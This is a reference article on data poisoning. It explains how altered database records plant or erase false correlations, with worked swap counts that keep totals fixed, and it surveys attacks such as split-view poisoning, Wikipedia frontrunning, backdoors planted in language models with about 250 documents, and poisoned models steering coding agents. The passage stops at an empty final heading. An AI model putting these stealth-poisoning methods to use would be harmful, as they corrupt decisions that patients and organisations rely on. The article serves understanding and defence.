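# Data poisoning through altered databases: how false correlations are planted, learned and prevented

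## What data poisoning and spurious correlations are

Data poisoning means deliberately changing, adding or removing data so that what a person or machine learns from it is wrong in a way the attacker wants. It is a branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. A poisoner can leave the program unchanged and alter the examples it learns from, because a learning system has no access to the world apart from the data it receives.

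Someone who can alter a database, whether as an employee, an intruder or an ordinary contributor of data, can make two unrelated things look related. A spurious correlation is a statistical association that does not reflect a real relation. A planted correlation is a spurious correlation that an attacker created on purpose. Data that nobody has tampered with also contain many spurious correlations, which is part of why planted ones are hard to recognise.

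### From the patient record to the model

Suppose a hospital keeps a database of 1,000 discharged patients. Each patient has one record, a row in a table with columns for age, diagnosis, treatment and whether the patient was readmitted within thirty days. An analyst who wants to predict readmission writes a query that copies the relevant columns, drops incomplete rows and turns the entries into numbers, such as 1 for a patient who took a certain drug and 0 for one who did not. A training program reads this extract and adjusts a model until its predictions fit the readmission column as closely as possible. The program has no access to the patients themselves, so if somebody changed a 0 to a 1 in the stored table before the query ran, the program treats that 1 like any other.

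All that the program has to work with is how often values occur, alone and together. For the drug and readmission, four counts hold everything:

| | Came back | Did not come back | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took the drug | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Did not take it | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The totals give the marginal distribution of each column, meaning how often each of its values occurs if one ignores all other columns: 400 patients took the drug, and 200 came back. The four inner cells give the joint distribution, which is how often combinations of values occur together. In this table the drug and readmission have nothing to do with each other, since 20% of patients came back whether they took the drug (80 of 400) or not (120 of 600). Correlation measures the departure from that situation. For two yes-or-no columns, with a and b as the inner cells of the top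 row and c and d below them, the usual coefficient is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

It runs from −1 to 1 and equals zero here, because 80 × 480 and 320 × 120 are the same number.

Suppose an attacker changes the inner cells to 140, 260, 60 and 540. Every total stays the same, so checking the columns one at a time reveals no change. Yet 35% of the patients who took the drug now appear to have come back, compared with 10% of the others, and φ has risen to about 0.31. This is called associative poisoning, in which an attacker changes which values occur together but leaves every marginal distribution unchanged.

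Working systems can depend on counts just as heavily. SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time, scored each word from four numbers, and Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, give the rule. The four are the number of spam messages in the training mail, the number of legitimate ones, and how many of each contain the word. They yield two shares: s, the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h, the share of legitimate messages that do. The raw score of the word is then

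s / (s + h)

If a word such as "invoice" appears in 10 of 1,000 spam messages and 90 of 1,000 legitimate ones, its score is 0.10, which suggests legitimate mail. Adding 100 spam messages that contain the word raises the score to 0.53. The filter then smooths these scores and combines the most significant ones to classify the whole message, without using the meaning of "invoice" at any step.

### Why training rewards any pattern that predicts

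A common training procedure, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write it, searches for the function f that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over all training records. In each record, x stands for the known columns and y for the value to predict, and the loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The term ρ(f), with its weight λ, penalises complicated functions to keep the model from memorising quirks of individual records. No term in the expression represents causes or how a record's contents were produced.

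On both of the hospital's tables, a model that predicts a 20% risk for every patient has an average squared error of 0.160. On the altered table, predicting 35% for patients who took the drug and 10% for the rest lowers the error to 0.145. On the original table, using the drug column does not lower the error. A model therefore learns to use the column when trained on the altered table and to ignore it when trained on the original, which would be right if both tables were true. The penalty on complexity does little to prevent this, because a planted pattern can be as simple as one column.

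The usual check does not catch the false pattern either. Analysts hold back part of their data and test the finished model on it. This test relies on what Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, that training and evaluation data come from the same distribution. If both come from the same altered database, the false pattern also predicts well in the test, and the error may be discovered only when the hospital applies the model to new patients.

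### Four sources of spurious correlation

A database with enough columns will contain false associations by chance alone. If the hospital records 200 variables unrelated to readmission and tests each at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will look significant. Most of these associations will disappear in a new sample of patients.

Correlations caused by confounding last longer. Doctors may give the drug mainly to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to return to hospital. That association will appear again next year and can be used to predict who returns. It is spurious only as evidence that the drug causes them to return. Biased data collection has a similar result. Barreno and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Mahoney and Chan of a well-known dataset for testing network intrusion detectors, in which artefacts of the data allowed a detector to tell attacks from normal traffic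 without using anything relevant to an attack.

Selective reporting can produce a misleading result from unaltered data, because the analyst chooses which analysis to report. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, examine linear regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with each of several variables. The sign of a variable's coefficient gives the direction of its apparent effect, and they prove that adding one well-chosen variable can reverse it. They treat each column of data as an arrow. If the arrow for x points roughly the same way as the arrow for the outcome, x has a positive coefficient. If the arrow for an added variable lies between those two, reaching the outcome by combining x and the new variable requires a step backwards along x, so x's coefficient turns negative. Given a large enough pool of candidate variables,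 an analyst can find one that does this with high probability, and the reversed result can be statistically significant.

This can happen without bad faith. Hu and Yang point to research on economic growth in which economists ran nearly 89 million regressions on 67 candidate variables. Half of the 18 top-ranked variables changed sign in more than 2% of the estimates drawn. Hu and Yang also cite the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who added or dropped variables in his regressions to get the outcome he wanted. Stapel also fabricated data, which goes beyond selective reporting and belongs to the last of the four sources, deliberate planting.

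A planted correlation comes from false records. Rerunning an analysis with other variables can test for selective reporting, and measuring how ill the patients were can test for confounding. These checks may not reveal that the hospital table was altered, because a real hospital with a harmful drug could have produced the same four counts. More data from the same source may contain the same alteration. Evidence from outside the table can settle whether the correlation is real. This could be trusted reference data, which the attacker could not influence, or a sign that somebody changed the records.

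### Two meanings of integrity

*Data Integrity*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), defines three properties that computer security distinguishes. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation, including by inserting or deleting it. Availability means that authorised people can access the data reliably and in time. The training text *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates a loss of integrity with a hospital that bases treatment decisions on altered patient data, and so misallocates resources and assigns people to inadequate procedures.

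Machine learning researchers applied the same terms to a model's errors. Barreno and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that makes a security filter let something harmful through, and an availability attack as one that makes it block so many harmless things that the system becomes hard to use. For machine learning, NIST defines an integrity violation more broadly, as forcing a model to make predictions that serve the attacker's objective.

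The same event can count as an attack in one of the two vocabularies but not in the other. If a spammer sends messages stuffed with everyday words, the mail server stores each message just as it arrived, so the database keeps its integrity, but the filter that trains on those messages may become useless. A clerk who changes a few diagnoses so that the model misjudges one patient violates integrity in both senses. A thief who copies the whole table breaches confidentiality but does not poison the data. It is safest to use "integrity" only for stored data and "targeted errors" for the model.

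### What attackers want, know and control

NIST published the standard classification of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The crudest form of attack, called availability poisoning in the taxonomy, makes the model worse on nearly everything until nobody can use it. Such attacks are usually easy to notice because accuracy drops on ordinary measures. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for a few chosen cases and can leave overall accuracy high. A backdoor is a planted link between a chosen trigger and a chosen output, and it is inactive when the trigger is absent. Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. *Machine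 Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a yellow sticker on a stop sign made the classifier report a speed limit. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the input that must carry the trigger.

The NIST taxonomy has no separate entry for a planted correlation between two ordinary columns. Planting one fits the taxonomy's broad definition of an integrity violation, and the closest listed attack is subpopulation poisoning, which shifts the predictions for everyone who shares certain features. Cinà and colleagues give an everyday example in which a company floods a customer with spam that mentions a competitor's name, until the customer's filter associates the name with spam and discards the competitor's real offers. A planted correlation can mislead people as well as predictive models, such as a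 researcher who uses a regression table to judge a drug's effect.

The taxonomy classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the training data and the model in full, through gray-box attacks to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows almost nothing. Partial knowledge can be enough for an attack to succeed. Nelson and colleagues tried to make SpamBayes reject one particular legitimate message by sending spam that contained words from it. With 300 such messages added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels, which are the values the model should learn to predict. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can shape the rest of a training example but not its label.

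The poisoning budget is the number or share of records that the attacker can change, add or remove. Barreno and colleagues summarise a worst-case result from learning theory, in which an attacker who controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from achieving an error rate of at most ε. For a 5% error rate, that share is about 4.8%. The bound holds within one formal model of learning, and practical budgets vary greatly with the method of attack. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, needed 341,700 extra messages, each containing one random word, to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages past a filter. Nelson and colleagues, who wanted legitimate mail blocked instead, made SpamBayes practically useless with 101 messages in a training set of 10,000. Their budget was small only when measured in messages, because at 204 messages, or 2% of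 the set, the attack mail contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail.

### Early history

Spam filters were the first test cases. At a conference at MIT in 2004, Graham-Cumming reported that random words got only 0.04% of modified spam past his filter, while a sender who could observe which of 10,000 messages arrived could work out a short list of words that succeeded. Those tricks mainly disguise a message. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, attacked the training data instead. They added 100 common English words to each spam message in a collection of 2,893 messages, and the share of rejected mail that really was spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, or from 94.5% to 84.5% when the filter kept only its most informative words. They doubted that spammers would cooperate, since the added words also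 made spam easier to catch, and any spammer who left them out would have an advantage over the others. In 2006 Graham-Cumming judged poisoning real "but either impractical or defeatable". Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to that year, when Perdisci and colleagues used fake network traffic to mislead a program that derived signatures for computer worms, though the 2004 experiment already fits the definition. After Nelson and colleagues published their attack in 2008, Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, called it very similar to the 2004 one and added that he had not seen spammers use it. By 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues had gone from word lists to computing damaging training points mathematically for support vector machines, a widely used family of classifiers.

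## How attackers come to alter stored data

An attacker can change the counts in the hospital's table by editing, adding or removing records. MITRE's *Data Manipulation*, an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, lists the same three methods and gives influencing an organisation's decisions as a possible aim. Each method requires different access and leaves different evidence.

### Editing, adding and removing records

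Editing a record requires permission to write to the table, or control of a program that has that permission. An edit doesn't change the number of records or their identifiers, so comparing the table's size from month to month won't reveal it. The old value survives only if the database keeps a backup or a log of changes, which administrators can often alter too, or if another system holds a copy. For example, if someone changes a patient's entry from "did not take the drug" to "took the drug", the pharmacy's records will still show no prescription.

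Adding false records takes far less access, because many databases are built to accept records from people who have no other rights over them. The attackers in the spam-filter experiments only had to send email. However, a false record stays in the table for anyone to inspect, usually with a date and the account that submitted it, and it raises the total number of records. An invented patient will also have no bills or blood samples elsewhere in the hospital.

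Deleting a record normally requires permission to delete. The total number of records falls, the numbering may skip, and other tables may still refer to the deleted record. Hospitals also delete records for ordinary reasons, so a gap is weak evidence of tampering. An attacker can also keep a record out of the training data without deleting it. A contributor can omit it from the start, which leaves no trace in the database. Someone with permission to edit can blank a single field. If the analyst drops incomplete rows before training, as in the hospital example, the record is left out of the training data but remains in the database.

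Access alone may not be enough for an attacker to alter stored data. MITRE notes that altering a complex system would probably take special expertise, and possibly specialised software, which an outsider needs time to acquire.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and software flaws

An insider has both the access and the expertise to alter stored data. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for an Israeli security institute, separates employees with a grievance, who tend to insert conspicuous errors, from insiders recruited by a rival or a foreign state, who plant small and lasting ones. These are profiles of possible attackers, not reports of actual cases. Hershkovitz also points to the scripts that clean and convert data before training. Anyone who can change such a script can alter the extracted data while the stored table stays correct, so an audit of the database will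 find nothing wrong.

An outsider who steals a password gains its owner's permissions, and any changes they make appear in the log under the owner's name. On 5 June 2026, according to the security company StepSecurity, an attacker used a compromised contributor account to add malicious files to a Microsoft code repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. The attack altered shared data, but its purpose was to run code on the computers of developers who opened the repository, not to mislead a model.

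Software flaws can give write access to someone without an account. One such flaw is SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text into a command in SQL, the standard database language, and the database executes part of that text as code. In February 2026, the security firm CodeWall found an SQL injection flaw in Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the software handled the values in users' requests safely but inserted the field names directly into its database commands. CodeWall's AI agent used the flaw to gain read and write access to the live database.

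The McKinsey case was a demonstration, and DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) later added details of the vulnerability programme under which it was invited. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the database held 3.68 million document passages for the AI to consult when answering and 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that control how the AI behaves. These figures come from CodeWall, and the flaw is better established than the full extent of the access. Hypothetically, a malicious intruder with the same access could have changed the AI's answers by rewriting the passages or the prompts, without retraining any model.

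### Contributors to pooled data

Some attackers are authorized to submit data. Hospitals pool patient records for research, companies buy datasets from vendors, and AI developers pay crowd workers to label examples. Each contributor can add false records or withhold true ones, and the recipient often cannot check the data against the original records. In 2020, two leading medical journals retracted studies based on hospital data from the company Surgisphere because nobody could verify the data.

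Crowd workers usually control only the labels, but that is enough to link a label to a feature of the examples. Hershkovitz cites research by Ahler and colleagues, who judged 25–35% of responses on the crowd-work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk suspicious or unreliable. Many of those workers may just have been careless. Hershkovitz infers that a coordinated 3–5% of workers could change a model's behaviour significantly. This is hypothetical, but coordination plausibly matters more than the number of workers, because careless mistakes tend to scatter, while workers acting together can put the same wrong label on the same kind of example. They can also label everything else correctly, which makes them hard to detect.

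In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes to the model. Hospitals might choose this method to keep patient records private. The coordinator cannot see the records, so a dishonest hospital, or an intruder inside an honest one, could poison the shared model with data that nobody else will inspect.

In 2016, a group of contributors attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, by sending it racist and inflammatory messages. Tay soon began producing similar messages, and Microsoft shut it down within about 16 hours of its release. The attackers needed only the permission to add messages, which Microsoft gave to every user.

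### Public sources copied into training sets

Large AI models train on text and images from millions of websites. For years, researchers assumed that an attacker could get false data into such a collection, but they didn't explain how. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out two ways to do it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

Attackers can alter some image datasets by buying expired domain names. These datasets store only a web address and a caption for each image, so anyone training on one has to download the images, perhaps years after the list was published. In the meantime some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and the people who download it see different content. In database terms, the attacker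 can edit the image column but not the caption column, which is enough to change which images and captions occur together.

The study estimated that $60 a year or less would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset it examined. In LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

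To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, which anyone could have done, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They poisoned none of them, and their server returned an error message instead of an image. To measure the effect of poisoning on a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of trials, the trained model then misclassified one chosen image as intended.

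The other method, frontrunning, exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, the copies of the whole encyclopedia that AI developers train on. Wikipedia produced these twice a month by going through the articles in a predictable order. Editors reverse most vandalism quickly, but an attacker who makes a false edit shortly before the copying process reaches an article can get it into the snapshot, where it remains after an editor corrects the live page. Carlini and colleagues used past edits and reversals to estimate that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected editing limits and bans on offending addresses to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

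Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from each original image, so a downloader can reject any image whose code no longer matches. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. When the researchers checked one older dataset, 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online had changed, and a strict check would discard all of them. Three datasets published after the study first appeared had no such codes. In May 2025, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance issued jointly with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, still described both methods as viable threats.

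Attackers also appear to need fewer documents than previously thought. Researchers had assumed that poisoning a larger model would take proportionally more documents, Fortune (2025) reported, until an experiment by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggested otherwise. According to *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), planting a backdoor took no more than 250 documents, and the number did not grow with the size of the model. The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model only produced gibberish. If the result holds for more damaging behaviour, an attacker would need far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia.

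Developers also download finished models, which carry the effects of training data the developers have never seen. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), from Taiwan's TechNews, covers a demonstration in which the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned a freely downloadable model in about an hour for less than $100. *Trained to betray*, a research post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes how poisoned datasets and models can lead AI coding agents to run malicious code.

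### Documented incidents

There are few confirmed cases of someone altering a database to mislead a model. Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases of data poisoning, but two are research demonstrations: the study by Carlini and colleagues and a 2018 experiment with data on patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. The other two are Tay and the Russian-linked Pravda network of more than 180 fake news sites.

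Pravda is a real operation, but its effect on trained models is much less certain. Investigators found over 1,900 links to its sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. Hershkovitz calls the poisoning successful and notes that leading chatbots gave no warning when asked about the network's content. But a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false article without having trained on it, so the lack of warnings does not show what the models learned.

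AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning, and reports that such groups once caused a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies to appear in DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. However, a search summary draws on current web pages, so the error may have lasted only as long as the posts.

Perhaps the closest match is an attack on the memories of AI assistants. Security researchers at Microsoft found web buttons in real use that offer to summarize a page but also make the user's assistant store a note, for example that the website is a trusted source for future recommendations. The attacker adds a false record to stored data to influence an AI system, but each record affects only one user's assistant, and no model trains on it.

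A larger commercial trade may exist in China. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a covert industry that inserts false data and backdoors into large models. The entry's summary is AI-generated and is weak evidence of the trade's scale. None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone changing existing records to make a model learn a false correlation.

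Such a case could easily go unnoticed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. A planted correlation may not have a trigger to find. The hospital would see only that its predictions were somewhat too high for one group of patients, and would probably blame a change in the patients or an ordinary modelling error. Hershkovitz observes that defenders usually have no clean version of the model for comparison. The NSA guidance suggests that slow changes in performance are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This rule may catch a crude attacker, but if an attacker alters only a few records a week, the effect will look like drift.

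A year may pass between the false entry and the first bad decision, and by then the hospital may have deleted the relevant logs. Even an organisation that catches an intruder is likely to check first what the intruder copied. It may never learn that some values changed unless it compares them with a backup from before the intrusion.

Undetected cases of data poisoning may be rare, because a criminal can sell stolen records or demand a ransom for them without waiting for anyone to train a model. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison the data. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

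## How altered records create a correlation

A few dozen altered records can create a statistically significant correlation in a table of 10,000. The number needed depends on the size of the table, how common the values are and how strong the false correlation has to look. The following example uses an invented hospital table with round numbers.

Suppose the database holds 10,000 patients, half of whom took a certain drug, and 10% of all patients later had a stroke. The drug has nothing to do with the strokes, so both groups have equally many:

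| | Stroke | No stroke | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took the drug | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Did not take it | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

### Swapping outcomes between patients

An attacker could make the drug look dangerous by swapping the stroke entries of two patients, one who took the drug and had no stroke and one who had a stroke without taking the drug. The table would then show 501 strokes among patients on the drug and 499 among the rest. The totals would still be 1,000 strokes and 5,000 patients on the drug, so neither marginal distribution would change. Swapping the two patients' drug entries instead would give the same four counts, so no one could tell from the counts which column the attacker changed.

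Each swap alters two records. After 30 swaps, or 0.6% of all records, the table shows 530 strokes in one group and 470 in the other. Analysts often judge such a difference with the chi-square test. For each of the four cells, they take the gap between the actual count and the count they would expect if the columns were unrelated, square it, and divide by the expected count. The sum here is

30²/500 + 30²/500 + 30²/4,500 + 30²/4,500 = 4.0

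Unrelated columns produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this result is statistically significant by the usual convention. With 29 swaps, the value would be 3.74, just below that threshold.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. After 30 swaps, the risk of stroke appears to be 10.6% for patients on the drug and 9.4% for the others. The attacker needs 250 swaps to make the drug appear to triple the risk, from 5% to 15%.

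| Swaps | Records altered | Apparent risk with drug | Apparent risk without | φ | Chi-square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.6% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 0.02 | 4.0 |
| 250 | 5% | 15% | 5% | 0.17 | 278 |
| 500 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0.33 | 1,111 |

The attacker can make at most 500 swaps, because by then every recorded stroke belongs to a patient on the drug. The correlation coefficient φ then reaches only 0.33, out of a theoretical maximum of 1, because half the patients took the drug and only a tenth had a stroke.

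### How many swaps it takes

The same reasoning covers any table in which two yes-or-no columns start out unrelated. Let N be the number of records, p the share of patients on the drug and q the share with a stroke. The numerator of φ is ad − bc, which is zero at the start. After k swaps it becomes

(a + k)(d + k) − (b − k)(c − k) = (ad − bc) + k(a + b + c + d) = kN

The denominator contains only the row and column totals, which the swaps leave alone, and it equals N² √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]. Dividing one by the other gives

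φ = (k/N) / √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

In the stroke table the square root is 0.15, so φ is k/1,500 and each swap adds 1/1,500 to it. The same formula applies to the altered readmission table at the start of this reference, where 60 swaps among 1,000 patients produced a φ of 0.31.

For a table with two rows and two columns, chi-square equals Nφ². The result therefore becomes significant when φ√N reaches 1.96, the square root of 3.84, which takes about

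k = 1.96 √[N p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

swaps. For the stroke table this is 29.4, so the attacker needs 30. The root in this formula, 15, is also the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. If many hospitals had the same totals and a harmless drug, the number of strokes among patients on the drug would typically differ from 500 by about 15. The attacker has to move the count by roughly two standard deviations.

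Because N is under the root, the number of swaps grows more slowly than the database:

| Patients | Swaps for a significant result | Records altered | Apparent risks | Swaps for 15% against 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 12% and 8% | 25 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.6% | 10.6% and 9.4% | 250 |
| 100,000 | 93 | 0.19% | 10.19% and 9.81% | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 294 | 0.06% | 10.06% and 9.94% | 25,000 |

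In a database of a million patients, 294 swaps make the drug's apparent effect statistically significant, but the two risks then differ by only 0.12 percentage points. Few doctors would change a prescription over such a small difference, and the drug column would barely improve a model's predictions. To make the risks appear to be 15% and 5%, the attacker has to alter 5% of the records, whatever the size of the database. So large databases are easier to poison only if the people who use them look at statistical significance and ignore the size of the effect.

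Planting a false correlation takes fewer altered records when the outcome is rare. If only 1% of the 10,000 patients had strokes, ten swaps, which alter 20 records, would be enough to make the correlation statistically significant. The apparent stroke risk would be 1.2% with the drug and 0.8% without it, so the drug would seem to raise the risk by half.

Real tables seldom start with exactly 500 strokes in each group. If an attacker made 30 swaps without looking at the counts, chance differences between the groups would cancel some of the effect about as often as they added to it, so the result would be significant only about half the time. Sixty swaps would raise that to about 98%. An attacker who can read the table can count the strokes first and make only as many swaps as needed. A stricter test doesn't help the hospital much, because lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%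 raises the number of swaps needed only from 30 to 43.

### Edits and additions that change the totals

Keeping the totals fixed takes the attacker almost no extra work. The 30 swaps alter 60 records. An attacker who only added false strokes to the records of patients on the drug would have to alter 61, and would raise the number of recorded strokes to 1,061.

An attacker who can only add records has a harder task. Adding 68 invented patients who took the drug and had a stroke would make the result significant, but it would also raise the numbers of patients, strokes and drug users. To keep the shares at 50% on the drug and 10% with a stroke, the attacker has to add ordinary-looking patients as well. The smallest set that works has 610 patients, of whom 61 took the drug and had a stroke, 244 took the drug and had no stroke, and 305 had neither the drug nor a stroke. Leaving out genuine records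 can also create a correlation, without any false entries.

Medical statisticians ask a similar question about honest data. The fragility index of a clinical trial is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for the result to gain or lose statistical significance. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, give a simulated trial with 400 patients in each group, in which 20 treated and 15 untreated patients had an event. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing, was 0.49. It would drop to 0.03 if seven of those 15 untreated patients had not had an event. These seven changes would lower the total number of events from 35 to 28, whereas four swaps would also make the result significant but keep the total at 35. Alexander and colleagues trace the idea back to an older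 index by Feinstein, which measured how much an estimate moves after one swap, where two outcomes change and all row and column totals stay fixed.

Published trials are often about this fragile. *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index to Statistically Nonsignificant Randomized Clinical Trial Results* (Khan, Fonarow and colleagues, 2020) examined 167 trials from three leading medical journals whose main result was not significant. The median number of events that had to be changed to make the result significant was eight, or about 0.8 for every 100 participants, and in 57 of the trials five or fewer were enough. In 68 trials, the number of changes needed was smaller than the number of participants who had dropped out. Many of these trials already showed some difference between groups, so they needed fewer changes than a perfectly balanced table would. Even so, one person could type in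 enough false entries in an afternoon to make a failed trial look successful.

### Associative poisoning

Statistical offices have long relied on swaps to preserve totals. The US Census Bureau protected the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010 mainly by exchanging the locations of randomly chosen households, as Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025) describe in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*. Such swaps don't change the marginal distributions of the variables involved, according to *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025). Random swaps tend to weaken the relation between a person's location and their other characteristics. An attacker also swaps values, but picks the pairs so that every swap pushes the correlation in the same direction.

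Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, formalized this as an attack and named it associative poisoning. Their attacker knows the training data and can change it, but has no knowledge of the model or control over its training. They express the four cells of a table as shares of all records: P₁₁ for records with both features, P₁₀ and P₀₁ for records with only one, and P₀₀ for records with neither. The attack adds ε to P₁₁ and P₀₀ and subtracts ε from P₁₀ and P₀₁. Every row and column contains one cell that grows and one that shrinks by the same amount, so the marginal distributions stay the same. In the stroke table, ε is k/N, so 250 swaps give an ε of 0.025. A negative ε makes the features occur together less often.

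Mohus and colleagues measure the result in two ways. One is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is another name for φ. The other is mutual information, which measures how much one column reveals about the other:

MI = Σ Pᵢⱼ ln [Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ)]

The sum runs over the four cells. The fraction compares how often a combination of values occurs with how often it would occur if the columns were unrelated. Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the marginal shares of the two values in the combination. Mutual information is zero when the columns are unrelated and positive otherwise, whether the correlation is positive or negative. In the stroke table, 250 swaps raise it from 0 to about 0.014.

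Their first theorem shows that when two features start out independent, any associative poisoning increases the features' mutual information and changes their correlation in direct proportion to ε. The formula they derive for the correlation is the one above, with ε in place of k/N.

### Erasing a real correlation

The second theorem covers the opposite aim. For any two yes-or-no features, an attacker can make both the correlation and the mutual information exactly zero by choosing

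ε = P₀₁P₁₀ − P₀₀P₁₁

Suppose the drug really tripled the risk of stroke, and the unaltered table showed 750 strokes among patients on the drug and 250 among the others. Then ε is 0.025 × 0.425 − 0.475 × 0.075 = −0.025, or 250 swaps in reverse. After those swaps, the table would show no link between the drug and stroke. An attacker who only wanted to make the effect statistically insignificant could stop after 221 swaps, leaving 529 strokes against 471. Hiding a strong effect takes far more swaps than faking a weak one, because the attacker has to remove nearly all of the strong effect.

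Researchers had published this operation years earlier as a way of making data fairer. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to train models on past hiring decisions without passing on a bias against women. They changed some rejected women to accepted and the same number of accepted men to rejected, so that the total number of acceptances stayed fixed. They called this "massaging". The number of pairs they needed was

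M = (difference in acceptance rates) × (number of women) × (number of men) / N

With a difference of 10 percentage points and two groups of 5,000, M is 250, as in the stroke table. Kamiran and Calders proved that this method removes the difference with the fewest possible changes if the totals must stay fixed. To choose which records to change, they scored every applicant with a preliminary model and relabelled the rejected women with the highest scores and the accepted men with the lowest, because these outcomes could most easily have gone the other way. An attacker who chose records the same way would leave fewer entries that look odd to a doctor reading them one at a time.

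### Columns of numbers

Age and blood pressure have no four-cell table, but an attacker can swap their values in the same way. Exchanging the blood pressures of two patients leaves every value in the column, so its mean and variance don't change. Mohus and colleagues show that if patients i and j have the values X and Y, exchanging their Y values changes the covariance, the numerator of the ordinary correlation coefficient, by

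(1/n)(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)(Yⱼ − Yᵢ)

where n is the number of records. Suppose a patient of 40 has a blood pressure of 150 and a patient of 70 has 120. Exchanging the two pressures adds 900/n to the covariance, because the higher pressure now belongs to the older patient.

This gives a simple rule, their third theorem. The records are sorted by X, and two neighbouring Y values are swapped whenever the larger comes first. Each swap raises the correlation, and when no swaps remain, it is as high as these two sets of values allow. Someone who wants a weaker effect can stop earlier. *Risk aggregation with empirical margins* (2015) recounts a related technique that risk analysts have used since Iman and Conover proposed it in 1982. It reorders the values within columns to give simulated data a chosen correlation, and insurers use it to model losses that tend to occur together.

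No such rule exists for mutual information. If older patients in the database already had much lower blood pressure, the exchange in the example would weaken a strong negative relation, making age less informative about blood pressure. In other data, the same exchange could make age more informative. Mohus and colleagues prove that it is never possible to tell which will happen from the two records alone. An attacker can therefore create a simple upward or downward trend by working pair by pair, but needs to know the whole joint distribution to create a more complicated dependence.

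### Leaving the other columns intact

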